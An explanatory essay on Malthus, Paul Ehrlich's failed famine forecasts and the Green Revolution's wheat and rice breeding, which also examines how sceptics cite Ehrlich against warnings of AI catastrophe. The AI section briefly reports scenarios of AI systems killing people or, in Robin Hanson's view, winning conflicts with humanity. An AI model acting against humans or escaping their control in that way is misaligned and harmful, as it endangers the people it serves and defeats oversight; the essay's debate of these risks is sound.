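# Failed famine predictions, the Green Revolution and the argument over AI catastrophe

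## What did Malthus and Ehrlich predict, and what happened?

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford University biologist who studied butterflies, predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death during the 1970s. That did not happen, and people who doubt that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe now cite the book as a standard example of an expert who frightened the public over nothing. Others reply that plant breeders and governments prevented the famines. An AI catastrophe here means human extinction, mass death or a permanent loss of human control, caused by AI. Much of the forecast attributed to Ehrlich comes from magazine pieces and interviews rather than from the book, and the reasoning behind it is 170 years older than the book.

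### Malthus's arithmetic

Thomas Robert Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, set out that reasoning in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* in 1798. In the young United States, where land was plentiful, the population had doubled in about 25 years, and Malthus took that as the rate of unchecked population growth. He thought farmers could at best add a fixed amount to the harvest in each 25-year period. If population and food both start at 1, after *n* periods population is 2ⁿ and food is 1 + *n*.

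| Years from the start | Population | Food | Food per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 75 | 8 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 16 | 5 | 0.31 |
| 225 | 512 | 10 | 0.02 |

Malthus extended the series to the last row, but he did not expect population to reach that level, because something would have to limit it long before then. Either people would marry later and have fewer children, or they would die sooner, of hunger, disease or war. A Malthusian is someone who believes that population tends to outgrow the food supply until hunger or other causes of death check it.

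The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but the argument needs more premises than the table shows. Population has to keep growing at the same rate for as long as the food lasts, so parents can't choose smaller families as they get richer. Food has to grow by a fixed amount rather than a fixed percentage. (A population that doubles in 25 years grows by about 2.8 per cent a year, so harvests that grew by 3 per cent a year would always stay ahead.) Both trends also have to continue undisturbed until population reaches the limit of the food supply.

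ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025) argues that basically all of Malthus's premises are at least a little wrong. Malthus's Britain was entering the demographic transition, in which death rates fall before birth rates do and the population grows quickly in between. Every society that has gone through this transition has done so only once, but Malthus assumed the rapid growth would continue indefinitely. Earlier farming populations grew so slowly that a new technique, a plague or an invasion could come before they reached the limit of their food supply. The post still gives Malthus's model a smaller role, because wages in Europe tended to rise after the Black Death killed much of the workforce, as the model implies.

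### The revival after 1945

Malthus's worry about population returned after the Second World War because public health programmes cut death rates in poor countries within a few years while birth rates stayed high. Ehrlich's main example was Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, where spraying with the insecticide DDT began in 1946 and quickly brought malaria under control. In the revised 1971 edition of his book, Ehrlich gives the island's death rate as 22 per thousand people in 1945 and 10 in 1954. A historian writing in The Conversation says the worry also came from the new science of ecology, which showed how fragile natural systems could be, and from the Cold War fear that crowded, poor countries would turn communist.

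Two books of warning followed in 1948, William Vogt's *Road to Survival* and Fairfield Osborn's *Our Plundered Planet*. From 1954 the Hugh Moore Fund, a campaign group, distributed over two million copies of a pamphlet with "The Population Bomb" on its cover, and Ehrlich took his title from it. Pierre Desrochers, a geographer at the University of Toronto, describes Ehrlich's book as just the latest in a long line of such works.

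Two bad harvests followed, in 1965 and 1966. According to Ehrlich's revised edition, food per person fell 2 per cent in 1966, only ten countries grew more than they consumed, and the United States shipped a quarter of its wheat crop, nine million tons, to India.

In *Famine 1975!*, published in 1967, the agronomist William Paddock and his brother Paul, a retired diplomat, expected the world's need for grain to outrun American surpluses by about 1975. They proposed triage, modelled on the way army surgeons sort the wounded. The United States would feed the countries that food could still save and send nothing to those beyond help, among which they counted India. Ehrlich praised their "courage and foresight", according to an encyclopaedia article on *The Population Bomb*.

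Ehrlich wrote his book with his wife, Anne, in about three weeks, though her name did not appear on the cover. Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation* recounts that the public ignored it at first. By 1971 it had sold more than two million copies, and Ehrlich went on to appear more than 20 times on *The Tonight Show*, then one of the most popular American television programmes.

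Ehrlich made much the same argument as Malthus, with newer numbers. World population was growing at about 2 per cent a year, a rate that doubles it in 35 years (dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate gives the approximate doubling time). In the poorer countries, home to two-thirds of humanity, doubling took 20 to 35 years. Kenya's population was doubling every 24 years, so Kenyans would need twice as much food, roads, power and doctors within 24 years just to keep the same standard of living. Ehrlich held that population had been outpacing food in the poor countries since about 1958, and that the few exporting countries could not make up the shortfall for long. He argued that growth would end through either fewer births or more deaths, and he saw no sign in the poor countries of the demographic transition that had lowered birth rates elsewhere.

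### What Ehrlich predicted, and where

In the prologue of the 1968 edition, Ehrlich wrote that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death", and that this would happen "in spite of any crash programs" begun at the time of writing. He said nothing could prevent a substantial increase in the world death rate. He allowed that a dramatic effort to grow more food could save many lives, but called this only a "stay of execution" unless population control came with it.

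In the 1971 edition, Ehrlich extended his forecast by ten years, writing that hundreds of millions would die in the 1970s and 1980s. He also raised his minimum for annual starvation deaths. In 1968 he had put it at three and a half million for that year, and he now put it at ten million for each year of the 1970s. He added that the high-yield wheat and rice of the Green Revolution might give the world another decade or two.

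Outside the book he gave interviews and wrote stories set in an imagined future, and critics regularly run all of it together.

| Claim | Where Ehrlich made it | Kind of text |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of millions starve in the 1970s | *The Population Bomb*, 1968 | Prediction |
| Hundreds of millions starve in the 1970s and 1980s, at least ten million a year in the 1970s | *The Population Bomb*, revised 1971 | Prediction |
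| 100–200 million starve each year within a decade | *Mademoiselle*, April 1970 | Magazine interview |
| 65 million Americans die in the 1980s | *The Progressive*, April 1970 | Imagined history, told from the year 2000 |
| American life expectancy drops to 42 by 1980 | "Eco-Catastrophe!", *Ramparts*, September 1969 | Story |
| England will not exist in 2000 | A talk in Britain | Spoken remark |

Several articles confuse the dates, sources or wording of Ehrlich's predictions. Ridley (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong*, dates the forecast of 100–200 million deaths a year to 1968. A nearly identical text, Genetic Literacy Project's *The battle to feed humanity is over* (2026), dates it to 1970, which fits the interview. RealClearMarkets' *Paul Ehrlich Wasn't Premature, He Was Wicked* (2026) attributes the figure of 65 million American deaths to the 1968 book. Ridley also presents the life expectancy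 of 42 as a plain warning, although it matches a passage in "Eco-Catastrophe!" where a government department announces it. Author Wars, a bibliographic website, lists that piece as short fiction and includes *Best SF: 1969* among its reprints. Washington Examiner's *The dark legacy of Paul Ehrlich's Population Bomb* reports that Ehrlich called England's disappearance likely. In the usual version of the remark, he was willing to bet on it at even money, which was still reckless.

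The book's second chapter also contains scenarios. In 2009, the Ehrlichs called them the book's biggest tactical error, because readers took them for forecasts despite a disclaimer.

Ehrlich's record looks somewhat better when his claims are judged separately. The interview's figure of 100–200 million deaths a year implies that one to two billion people would have starved within ten years, out of a world population of about 3.7 billion. The minimum in his revised book is a tenth of the lower figure. The invented history in which 65 million Americans die is a scenario, like a war game, rather than a forecast, though Ehrlich certainly meant it to alarm. But the interview was not fiction, and the prologue was wrong regardless of his other claims. Its prediction was on the first page, with a date and a rough number.

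### What happened

World population grew roughly as Ehrlich expected. In 1968, when there were 3.5 billion people, he put the doubling time at 37 years, which implied 7 billion by 2005. The population reached 7 billion in about 2011, and Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* gives the current figure as 8.3 billion.

The deaths Ehrlich predicted did not occur. The world death rate is a good test because he explicitly predicted that it would rise, and because nobody has to decide which deaths count as starvation. It fell from 13 per thousand people in 1965–74 to 10 in 1985–90, according to the encyclopaedia article, and to 8 in 2023, according to Reason. The Washington Examiner starts from 17 in 1960, which exaggerates the decline because China was then in the middle of the worst famine of the century. The death rate can also mislead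 because fast-growing populations are young, and young populations have low death rates even when people's health is poor. Life expectancy avoids that problem, and it rose from 57 years in 1968 to 73 in 2023.

Food supply grew faster than population. Reason reports that daily calories per person have risen by more than a third since the 1960s, and that the undernourished share of people in developing countries fell from 37 per cent in 1969–71 to 8.2 per cent in 2024. The 2024 figure is an estimate for the whole world, including rich countries, so the fall in developing countries was somewhat smaller. It still amounts to about 670 million people. India, which the Paddocks had considered hopeless, went on to export grain.

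The figures for famine deaths are rougher. The first and last rows below are Ridley's totals for famines that killed more than 100,000 people each. The middle rows are sums of historians' estimates for individual famines, and those estimates vary widely.

| Decade | Deaths in famines | Among the largest |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | about 30 million | China, Biafra (Nigeria) |
| 1970s | roughly 2–4 million | Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ethiopia |
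| 1980s | roughly 1–2 million | Ethiopia, Sudan, Mozambique |
| 2010s | 1.1 million | Somalia, South Sudan |

Ridley's comparison of the 1960s with the 2010s is true but a little misleading. Most of the 30 million died in China's famine of 1959–61, after Mao Zedong's government had forced farmers into communes and taken grain they needed to eat. That famine ended years before Ehrlich published, so its absence from later decades is not evidence for or against his forecast. Even the highest estimates for the two decades he named, which are the ones that test it, total six million deaths. That is 3 per cent of 200 million, the least that "hundreds of millions" can mean.

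Millions of people did die in those famines, and some looked at the time like the beginning of what Ehrlich had described. Floods struck Bangladesh in 1974, the price of rice soared and farm labourers lost their work. The government counted 26,000 dead; later estimates run to a million or more. The economist Amartya Sen showed that the country had more food per person in 1974 than in the years on either side, and that people starved because they could not afford rice. Drought struck Ethiopia between 1983 and 1985, during a civil war, and the government obstructed relief to rebel-held areas. Between 400,000 and a million people died. Population growth may have left poor families in both countries with less to fall back on, but neither famine fitted Malthus's account, in which food runs short because there are too many people.

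In 1974 it was harder to tell whether Ehrlich's predictions were wrong. Grain prices had jumped around the world, and the Sahel was coming out of years of drought. Mother Earth News, an American back-to-the-land magazine, introduced an interview with Ehrlich by saying that many of his predictions were "already becoming too horribly true".

Ehrlich's prediction comes much closer to the actual death toll if all deaths from hunger are counted, since most of them happen outside famines. As he pointed out, hungry people weaken and then catch a disease, which is recorded as the cause of death if anything is recorded at all. The United Nations keeps no official count of deaths from hunger. The historian in The Conversation gives a figure of about 8,500 young children dying of malnutrition every day, or roughly three million a year, and in 2009 Ehrlich suggested that 200 to 300 million people had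 died of hunger since 1968. If so, the "hundreds of millions" of deaths he predicted did happen, but over forty years instead of ten. However, hunger was already killing people on an enormous scale when he wrote. His revised edition cites one estimate of 10 to 20 million deaths in a single year. He predicted that hunger would get far worse, but it declined.

### Ehrlich's defence, and the obituaries

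Ehrlich admitted errors of emphasis and timing, and said the book should have paid more attention to overconsumption and inequality. He did not give up its main claim, even after he lost a public bet on metal prices to the economist Julian Simon in 1990. According to Ridley, in 2008 he still expected the death rate to rise. The NESS, a blog by scientific sceptics, reports that in an interview about fifty years after the book he argued that he had been mostly right. Econlib quotes a short piece he wrote in *Nature* around 2021, which said that population growth "could overwhelm even current levels of nutrition".

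Ehrlich's best-known defence came in 2023, after his appearance on the television programme *60 Minutes* was widely mocked. He posted, "If I'm always wrong so is science", arguing that other scientists had always reviewed his work, including *The Population Bomb*. He added that he had made some mistakes, "but no basic ones". This is a weak reply, because a prediction can look reasonable to reviewers and still turn out to be wrong, and anyone can check whether the famines came.

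Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026, aged 93. Stanford University's *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026) honoured him as a giant of population biology. The subheading of *The New York Times* obituary called his predictions "premature", a word that annoyed his critics more than anything else in the coverage. Ridley answered that Ehrlich had been "radically, completely, spectacularly wrong". The reaction on social media was harsher, and the Breakthrough Institute's *The Cruelty Is the Point* reports hundreds of hostile posts in a week.

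Writing for Population Connection, a group Ehrlich helped to found, Nater (2026) complained in *The response to Paul Ehrlich's death* that the vast majority of stories focused on him as a controversial public figure and neglected his work as a respected scientist. The geographer Danny Dorling took a position between Ehrlich's defenders and his critics in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (2026), published in *Nature*. He credited Ehrlich with alerting the public to real environmental problems, but faulted him for stressing population at the expense of other causes, in a way that influenced oppressive policies.

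The critics have the stronger argument about the word "premature". Calling the famine predictions premature implies that the famines are still coming, which is a new prediction, without a date, that needs its own evidence. The available evidence points the other way. The United Nations expects population to peak at just over 10 billion around 2080, and the historian at ACOUP maintains that farmers can already grow enough food for 10.5 billion.

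The quarrel resumed on 18 November 2026, when the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), one of the most prestigious American scientific journals, published a tribute that called Ehrlich a "visionary". Demsas (2026) replied on 3 December with *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, in the online magazine The Argument. She objected that the tribute has only one paragraph on *The Population Bomb* and puts "failed predictions" in quotation marks, as if the failure were a matter of opinion. It also leaves out his support for compulsory sterilisation in India, the omission that angers her most. She does credit him for being specific, since vaguer predictions would have been much harder to prove wrong. But her title goes too far, because Ehrlich was about right on how fast population would grow, and his early work on how butterflies and plants evolve together had made his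 name among biologists before he wrote about famine.

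## How is Ehrlich's failure used in arguments about AI?

Comparisons between Ehrlich and people who warn about AI became common in the spring of 2023. That March, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and hundreds of others in technology signed an open letter urging AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied in *Time* magazine that a pause was not enough. He wrote that the most likely result of building a superhuman AI was that "literally everyone on Earth will die".

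Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023), published the same week, treats Yudkowsky as a second Ehrlich, just as sure of himself and unwilling to name a date after which he would admit he was wrong. It concludes that he will prove just as mistaken. Bailey (2023), in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, asked readers only to take AI fears "with a grain of salt". The harshest reply was *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, in which James A. Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called the existential threat "nonsense with no basis in fact".

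More comparisons followed in 2026. In April Ben Landau-Taylor, who studies industry and society, included Ehrlich's predictions in a century of failed prophecies in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, posted that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Forlini (2026) reported that the post had over 150 million views within two days. On 11 September the editorial board of Issues & Insights, an American opinion site, responded with *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026). In November the computer scientist Ben Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, traced today's AI forecasts back to Ehrlich through the computer models of the 1970s.

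The psychologist Steven Pinker had made several of the same points in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), before most people had heard of the argument over AI catastrophe. All these writers think Ehrlich was wrong, but they draw five different arguments from failed prophecies like his, and most use more than one.

| Premises | Conclusion | Who argues this |
|---|---|---|
| Experts have often predicted catastrophe and been wrong. The AI warning is another such prediction. | It is probably wrong too. | Bailey, Issues & Insights, Lewis, Pessimists Archive |
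| People like stories about the end of the world and spread them whether or not the evidence is good. | The popularity of the AI warning is poor evidence that it is true. | Landau-Taylor, Pinker, Lewis, Pessimists Archive |
| The forecast extends an exponential curve. Numbers and simulations make such curves look more certain than they are. | The forecast deserves less authority than it gets. | Recht |
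| People find ways round shortages and dangers, as farmers did. AI is a danger of the same kind. | People will deal with it. | Pessimists Archive; in part Landau-Taylor |
| Fear of a catastrophe leads governments to do harm. | Governments should not act on the AI alarm. | Pessimists Archive, Lewis; in part Pinker |

### The record of doom predictions

Bailey makes the argument from past failures most plainly. Besides Ehrlich, he lists the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who in 1963 put the odds at about three to one against humanity's survival, with nuclear war in mind. S. Dillon Ripley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, expected 75 per cent of animal species to be extinct by 2000, and the geologist Colin Campbell thought a peak in oil production might lead to "the extinction of homo sapiens". The board at Issues & Insights reasons the same way, writing that it would worry about Coxon's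 warning if it had not heard countless others. In a May piece on climate, Issues & Insights (2026) had already complained that journalists still treat people like Ehrlich as respected experts.

Several entries on these lists are weaker than they look. Russell's three-to-one odds against survival still allowed a one-in-four chance of it, so humanity's survival counts only modestly against him. The editorial quotes President Jimmy Carter's warning in 1977 that the world could use up its proven oil reserves by the end of the next decade, but omits his condition that consumption keep growing by 5 per cent a year. It then answers him with a rise in American reserves, though he was talking about the world's. Coxon's post was about what AI developers believe could happen, but the line at the top of the editorial shortens it to a flat statement of his own that AI "can kill us all".

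In 2019, a commentator expected the next pandemic to kill tens of millions of people very quickly. Lewis counts this as a failed panic because Covid-19 killed 7 million in three years. That is the official count, and the World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone. Even on the lower figure, the warning is a poor example of a false alarm, because a deadly pandemic began within months.

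The interwar fear of bombing is harder to classify. Landau-Taylor quotes Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, telling Parliament in 1932 that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. Landau-Taylor treats this as a failed prediction because he asks only whether civilisation ended, and it did not. But he estimates that the war killed around 7 per cent of Europe's people, and most people who worry about an AI catastrophe would call a similar death toll a catastrophe.

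The sceptics also disagree about nuclear war. Bailey considers it a failed prophecy, while Lewis calls nuclear weapons the only technology ever built with the potential for existential catastrophe, and Pinker lists nuclear war with climate change among threats that are "nowhere near being solved". Lewis and Pinker, two of the best-known sceptics, therefore accept that a disaster can be a real danger for eighty years without happening. They judge the danger of nuclear weapons by how the weapons work, and people who warn about AI catastrophe want them to judge AI the same way. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, rejects the inference that the next warning is false because earlier ones were.

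In Overcoming Bias' *This Time Is Always Different*, the economist Robin Hanson bases his argument about AI on past upheavals rather than past predictions like Ehrlich's. He argues that opponents of each upheaval could point to some way in which it was unprecedented, and that regions that blocked big changes have on average done badly. He therefore wants concrete reasons to think AI is unusually bad before he would resist it, though he concedes that each big change "probably does risk inducing huge losses". He is also calm partly because he regards AI systems as humanity's descendants and expects them to win conflicts with us, as descendants usually do. Many of the people he is answering would consider that outcome the catastrophe they fear.

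### The appetite for doom

Landau-Taylor focuses more on why there are so many prophecies than on whether they failed. He argues that the public had no such fear during the Industrial Revolution, and that in the nineteenth century only intellectuals worried that coal would run out. In his account, popular dread of technology began after the First World War. Since 1945 its focus has shifted from radioactive fallout to nuclear winter, and from overpopulation to pollution, global warming and AI. He says people expect each catastrophe within twenty or thirty years and lose interest once that time has passed.

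According to Landau-Taylor, each fear develops in two steps. First, some thinkers argue, usually correctly, that a process would destroy civilisation if it went far enough. Then some of them describe it happening within a decade or two, using much looser assumptions, and journalists and film-makers drop any remaining caveats. Ehrlich's predictions of famine by particular dates belong to the second step. Landau-Taylor thinks AI forecasters make the same unjustified leap from saying a catastrophe is possible to saying it is close.

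Other writers explain the appetite differently. The essayist at Pessimists Archive attributes it to evolution, and Pinker adds that audiences see gloomy commentators as responsible. Lewis blames competition for attention online and a loss of faith in democratic government after the 11 September 2001 attacks and the 2008 financial crisis.

These explanations may all be correct without showing that a given warning is false, because an audience that enjoys stories of doom will pass on a true one as eagerly as an invented one. The argument does undermine the use of public concern, or a long list of eminent signatories, as evidence of danger. Landau-Taylor accepts that each prediction has its own reasoning, and he writes that predictions are worth judging "on their technical merits", apart from the trend. An earlier Palladium essay, *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, rates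 the premises behind AI doom from "pretty likely but not proven" to "very unlikely but not disproven", so it does not treat them as nonsense. Landau-Taylor also mentions fears that never caught on with the public, including engineered pandemics. If those dangers are serious, a lack of public concern is not good evidence of safety either.

### Exponential curves

Recht says little about Ehrlich's forecast and more about a later computer model. In 1972 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *The Limits to Growth*, a report for the Club of Rome, an international group of business people, officials and scientists. The team had built a simulation called World3 of how population, food, industry, pollution and non-renewable resources affected one another. More industry raised harvests, for example, but it also used up ore and caused pollution that later reduced harvests. When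 the team assumed that people would carry on as before, the simulated population and industry outgrew what the planet could support, then collapsed within about a hundred years.

A calculation in the book shows why exponential growth is alarming. Suppose a mineral would last *s* years at today's rate of use. If use grows at a rate *r*, it lasts only ln(1 + *rs*)/*r* years. The world's known chromium would have lasted 420 years at constant use, but only 95 with use growing by 2.6 per cent a year. Five times as much chromium would last 154 years at that growth rate, but 2,100 years if use stopped growing. A mistake about growth can therefore change the date far more than a mistake about the size of the deposits.

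A curve can also fit for decades and then fail. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes a half-joking paper in which the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a formula to past population figures. In their formula, the growth rate keeps rising and the population becomes infinite on November 13, 2026. The formula gives 5.0 billion people for 1990, close to the actual 5.3 billion, but 10.9 billion for 2010, when the actual population was 7.0 billion.

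The journalist Gregg Easterbrook calls this kind of mistake the "Fallacy of the Uninterrupted Trend" and uses Ehrlich as an example, because Ehrlich thought population growth would never slow. This doesn't quite explain why the predicted famines didn't happen. Ehrlich's population forecast held up fairly well, but he underestimated how much food production would grow.

Ehrlich and the World3 team expected disaster when growth reached a limit, whereas people who fear AI expect disaster if its abilities don't reach one soon enough. If Ehrlich's failure shows that technology tends to overcome its limits, it is, if anything, a reason to expect AI to keep improving. The essayist at Pessimists Archive trusts innovation to overcome scarcity but criticises Yudkowsky for assuming that intelligence has no diminishing returns. These positions are compatible, but the second needs evidence about AI, which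 Ehrlich's failure doesn't provide.

Recht's first complaint is about authority. He borrows a phrase from Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and politics, who calls such forecasts "technologies of hubris" because they turn a political choice into a technical one and shut out people without the approved expertise. That objection would stand even if the forecasts were accurate, and Recht himself does not claim that the AI curve will flatten. The objection fits World3 at least, because its charts made Ehrlich's rough sums look more precise than anyone's knowledge of pollution or ore deposits could justify.

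Recht's second complaint is that engineers with enough money can make a forecast come true, and AI companies are getting trillions of dollars. He describes *AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025 in which AI systems come to automate AI research, as a record of what technology executives have said they want, and calls such documents "design documents, not forecasts". Nobody in 1968 was investing money to bring about famine, so if Recht is right, Ehrlich's failure gives little reason to relax about AI. He ends by saying that the technologists' desires "are what should scare us". He overstates his case when he says that the companies want a machine god that will kill people or keep them as pets. They are planning and budgeting for more capable systems, and the killing in the scenario happens because those plans go wrong.

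### Human ingenuity

The Pessimists Archive essayist argues that the predicted famines were avoided because agricultural efficiency tripled while world population doubled, and writes, "People are not burdens; we can innovate out of resource scarcity." Pinker says prices are part of the reason. As the easily extracted supply of a resource runs down, its price rises, which encourages people to use less, dig deeper or find substitutes. For food, he also credits agricultural science, democratic government and falling birth rates as people escape poverty.

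This argument applies to AI only if a dangerous machine is a problem like a shortage of wheat. Rising prices reward whoever grows more wheat, but it is not obvious what would similarly reward a company for making its AI safe. Pessimists Archive gives no reason to treat the two problems alike. Pinker does not draw this comparison, although readers sometimes cite his list of apocalypses as if he did. He puts overpopulation among threats that are "less fanciful, but are already being blunted", and AI in a different group with the Y2K bug, which people feared would make computers fail on 1 January 2000 because programs stored years as two digits.

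Pinker's evidence on Y2K is better than anything these writers offer on famine, because it includes a comparison. The world spent about a hundred billion dollars on repairs, but many countries and small businesses did nothing and had no trouble either. The comparison isn't perfect, since some of those that did nothing were using software its makers had already fixed. Pinker himself adds that Y2K does not mean "that all warnings of potential catastrophes are false alarms". He dismisses AI doom for reasons unrelated to famine, arguing that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate, and that people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI would be unlikely to put it in charge of the world without testing it. He returned to the subject in 2026 in an exchange of letters with Scott Alexander.

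Landau-Taylor credits "the normal operation of industry" with solving both scarcity and pollution. That is plausible for metals, but his own account contradicts it for pollution, because he notes that most wealthy countries mandated the improvements during the 1970s. Governments also agreed by treaty in 1987 to phase down the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. In those cases scientists raised an alarm, governments forced companies to change, and the problem shrank. People worried about AI are asking for something much closer to that than to leaving the problem to industry.

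The most careful statement of the argument is in The Edgy Optimist's *False Prophets of Doom*, an essay on Ehrlich's death that does not mention AI. The essay argues that Ehrlich chronically underestimated innovation and that anyone looking ahead has to allow for such a long-lasting pattern, but it adds, "You can't rely on that happening."

### The harm done by alarm

The last argument is about policy, and it could hold even if AI is dangerous. According to Pessimists Archive, governments that took Ehrlich's ideas seriously imposed forced sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China. Demsas recounts that Ehrlich himself wanted the United States to send helicopters and surgical instruments for a coercive sterilisation campaign in India. That does not establish how far either government acted because of him.

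The essayist sees "grim echoes" in Yudkowsky's proposal that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and argues that even a six-month pause would kill people by delaying new drugs. The essay also calls Ehrlich and Yudkowsky fatalists who leave people nothing to do but wait for death. But both men proposed drastic action, which is what the essayist really objects to.

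Lewis thinks that turning the many published norms for responsible AI into law would stifle economies and hurt poorer people most. Bailey objects that the open letter asked developers to be confident of good effects before they build. Nobody has that foresight, Bailey argues, so companies should learn by trial and error. These are reasonable worries about regulation, but the Indian and Chinese cases do little to support them. Officials there forced operations on poor people or punished them for having children. A pause on training AI would restrain a few very large companies, and the harm would be delayed benefits.

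Pinker's examples fit the general claim better. The United States built up its nuclear arsenal in the 1960s because it feared a Soviet missile lead that did not exist, and it invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that Iraq might have had. Pinker also fears that people will resign themselves to catastrophe. In a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, most of those who expected their way of life to end within a century agreed that people should concentrate on looking after themselves and those they love.

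Landau-Taylor also briefly claims that Yudkowsky's predictions inspired Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Dario Amodei and others to found today's leading AI companies. If so, the alarm about AI has already helped to speed up its development, a harm Yudkowsky would recognise too.

### The opposite reading

Other writers conclude from the same history that famine was a real danger and receded because people worked to prevent it. Environmental History's *Remembering Paul Ehrlich* attributes the escape largely to the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yield wheat and rice through much of Asia and Latin America, and describes it as a broad campaign by governments and research institutes. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, also treats the problem as real and the solution as something people had to build. World Hunger Education Service's *Paul Ehrlich, Who Warned of Famines, Passes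 Away* gives Ehrlich some of the credit because his warnings, it says, helped spur the American government to set up its Famine Early Warning System. That is a stretch, because the system dates from 1985, when famine in Ethiopia was a much more pressing reason to create one. But the argument holds even if Ehrlich's warnings had no effect. If plant breeders and governments prevented the famines, the absence of mass starvation does not show that the danger was imaginary, and an AI catastrophe might also fail to happen only because enough people worked to prevent it. Whether they did prevent the famines depends on how much grain Asia would have grown without the new varieties.

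## Why did the predicted famines not come?

Indian farmers harvested 0.86 tonnes of wheat per hectare in 1960 and 2.79 tonnes in 2000, according to Fenske, Mirza and Kala (2018). Nitrogen fertiliser was the obvious way to raise yields, but the tall wheat that Indians grew in 1960 could not take much of it. Heavy doses made the plants taller and their ears heavier until wind or rain knocked them over, which breeders call lodging, and the farmer lost much of the grain. Farmers needed plants that could turn fertiliser into grain. The economist Theodore Schultz argued in 1964 that better advice alone would gain poor farmers little, because they already made efficient use of the crops and tools they had.

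### Short wheat and short rice

Wheat breeders got the short stems they needed from Norin 10, a Japanese variety that grew only about 60 centimetres tall. It carries two genes that make the stem respond weakly to gibberellin, a hormone that lengthens it, while the ears still grow to almost normal size. *Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) explains that a shorter plant puts less of its growth into straw and more into grain, and that its short, stiff stem can hold up a heavy ear. Grain made up roughly a third of the above-ground weight of tall wheat, and breeders eventually raised that to about half.

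Orville Vogel, a breeder in Washington State, began crossing Norin 10 with American wheat in 1949. His material reached Norman Borlaug in Mexico in 1953, according to *The Green Revolution at the End of the Twentieth Century* (Evenson and Gollin, 2001). Borlaug ran a wheat programme there for the Rockefeller Foundation and had spent his first years breeding plants to resist rust, a fungal disease.

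Borlaug's team grew two wheat crops a year in Mexico. They sowed in spring in the highlands near Toluca, at about 2,600 metres, then took the seed some 1,000 kilometres north-west to the irrigated Yaqui Valley, close to sea level, and sowed again in autumn. A new variety takes many generations of crossing and selection, so two generations a year roughly halved the breeding time. Moving the seed also had an unplanned benefit. Many kinds of wheat flower only when the days reach a certain length, and day length during the growing season differed between the two sites. Plants that depended on day length did badly at one site or the other, and the breeders discarded them. The surviving plants flowered on time across a wide range of latitudes, including the plains of India and Pakistan.

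Rice breeding followed a similar course. In 1962 breeders at the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) in the Philippines crossed Peta, a tall Indonesian rice, with Dee-geo-woo-gen, a short one from Taiwan. They released the best offspring in 1966 as IR8. A different gene shortens its stem, by reducing how much gibberellin the plant makes. IR8 was also insensitive to day length. It ripened in about 130 days, while many traditional varieties took 160 or more, so farmers often had time to grow a second crop.

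IR8 had chalky grain and little resistance to pests, and breeders spent the next decades correcting such faults. Evenson and Gollin cite an Indian estimate that the first short rice varieties would have suited only about 35 per cent of the country's rice land. Later varieties with resistance to local pests and diseases raised the share above 80 per cent. By 1998 breeders in more than 100 countries had released over 8,000 modern varieties of 11 food crops, most of them after ten years or more of work.

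The wheat spread fast. Borlaug took seed to India in 1963, and India and Pakistan released short varieties in about 1965. According to Gollin and colleagues, farmers in those two countries, Nepal and what is now Bangladesh had planted nearly 10 million hectares with them by 1970. By 1977–78 that area had doubled, to about two-thirds of the four countries' wheat land. Farmers could save the seed and sell it to their neighbours, so the varieties did not depend on officials to reach every village.

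| Approximate wheat yield, tonnes per hectare | 1960 | 1970 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 1.4 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| India | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Pakistan | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.5 |

Mexico's wheat yield began rising earlier. It was about 0.9 tonnes per hectare in 1950, and rust resistance, irrigation and fertiliser were raising it before the short varieties came out in 1962. In India and Pakistan most of the increase in yield came after 1970, but India's wheat harvest had already grown from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. A person who lives mainly on grain eats about 200 kilograms of it a year, so the extra eight million tonnes could feed some 40 million people.

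### Water, fertiliser and prices

Short wheat gives its best yields only with plenty of water and fertiliser, so it is hard to say how much of the increase came from the seed. Some invented yields, in tonnes per hectare, show the difficulty.

| | Little water or fertiliser | Plenty of both |
|---|---|---|
| Tall wheat | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Short wheat | 1.1 | 3.0 |

A farmer who changes the seed first gains 0.1 tonnes from it, then 1.9 from water and fertiliser. A farmer who starts with water and fertiliser gains 0.5 tonnes from them, then 1.5 from the seed. Both gain two tonnes in total, but the seed's share is 5 per cent in the first case and 75 per cent in the second. Much of the argument about the Green Revolution depends on which order people choose.

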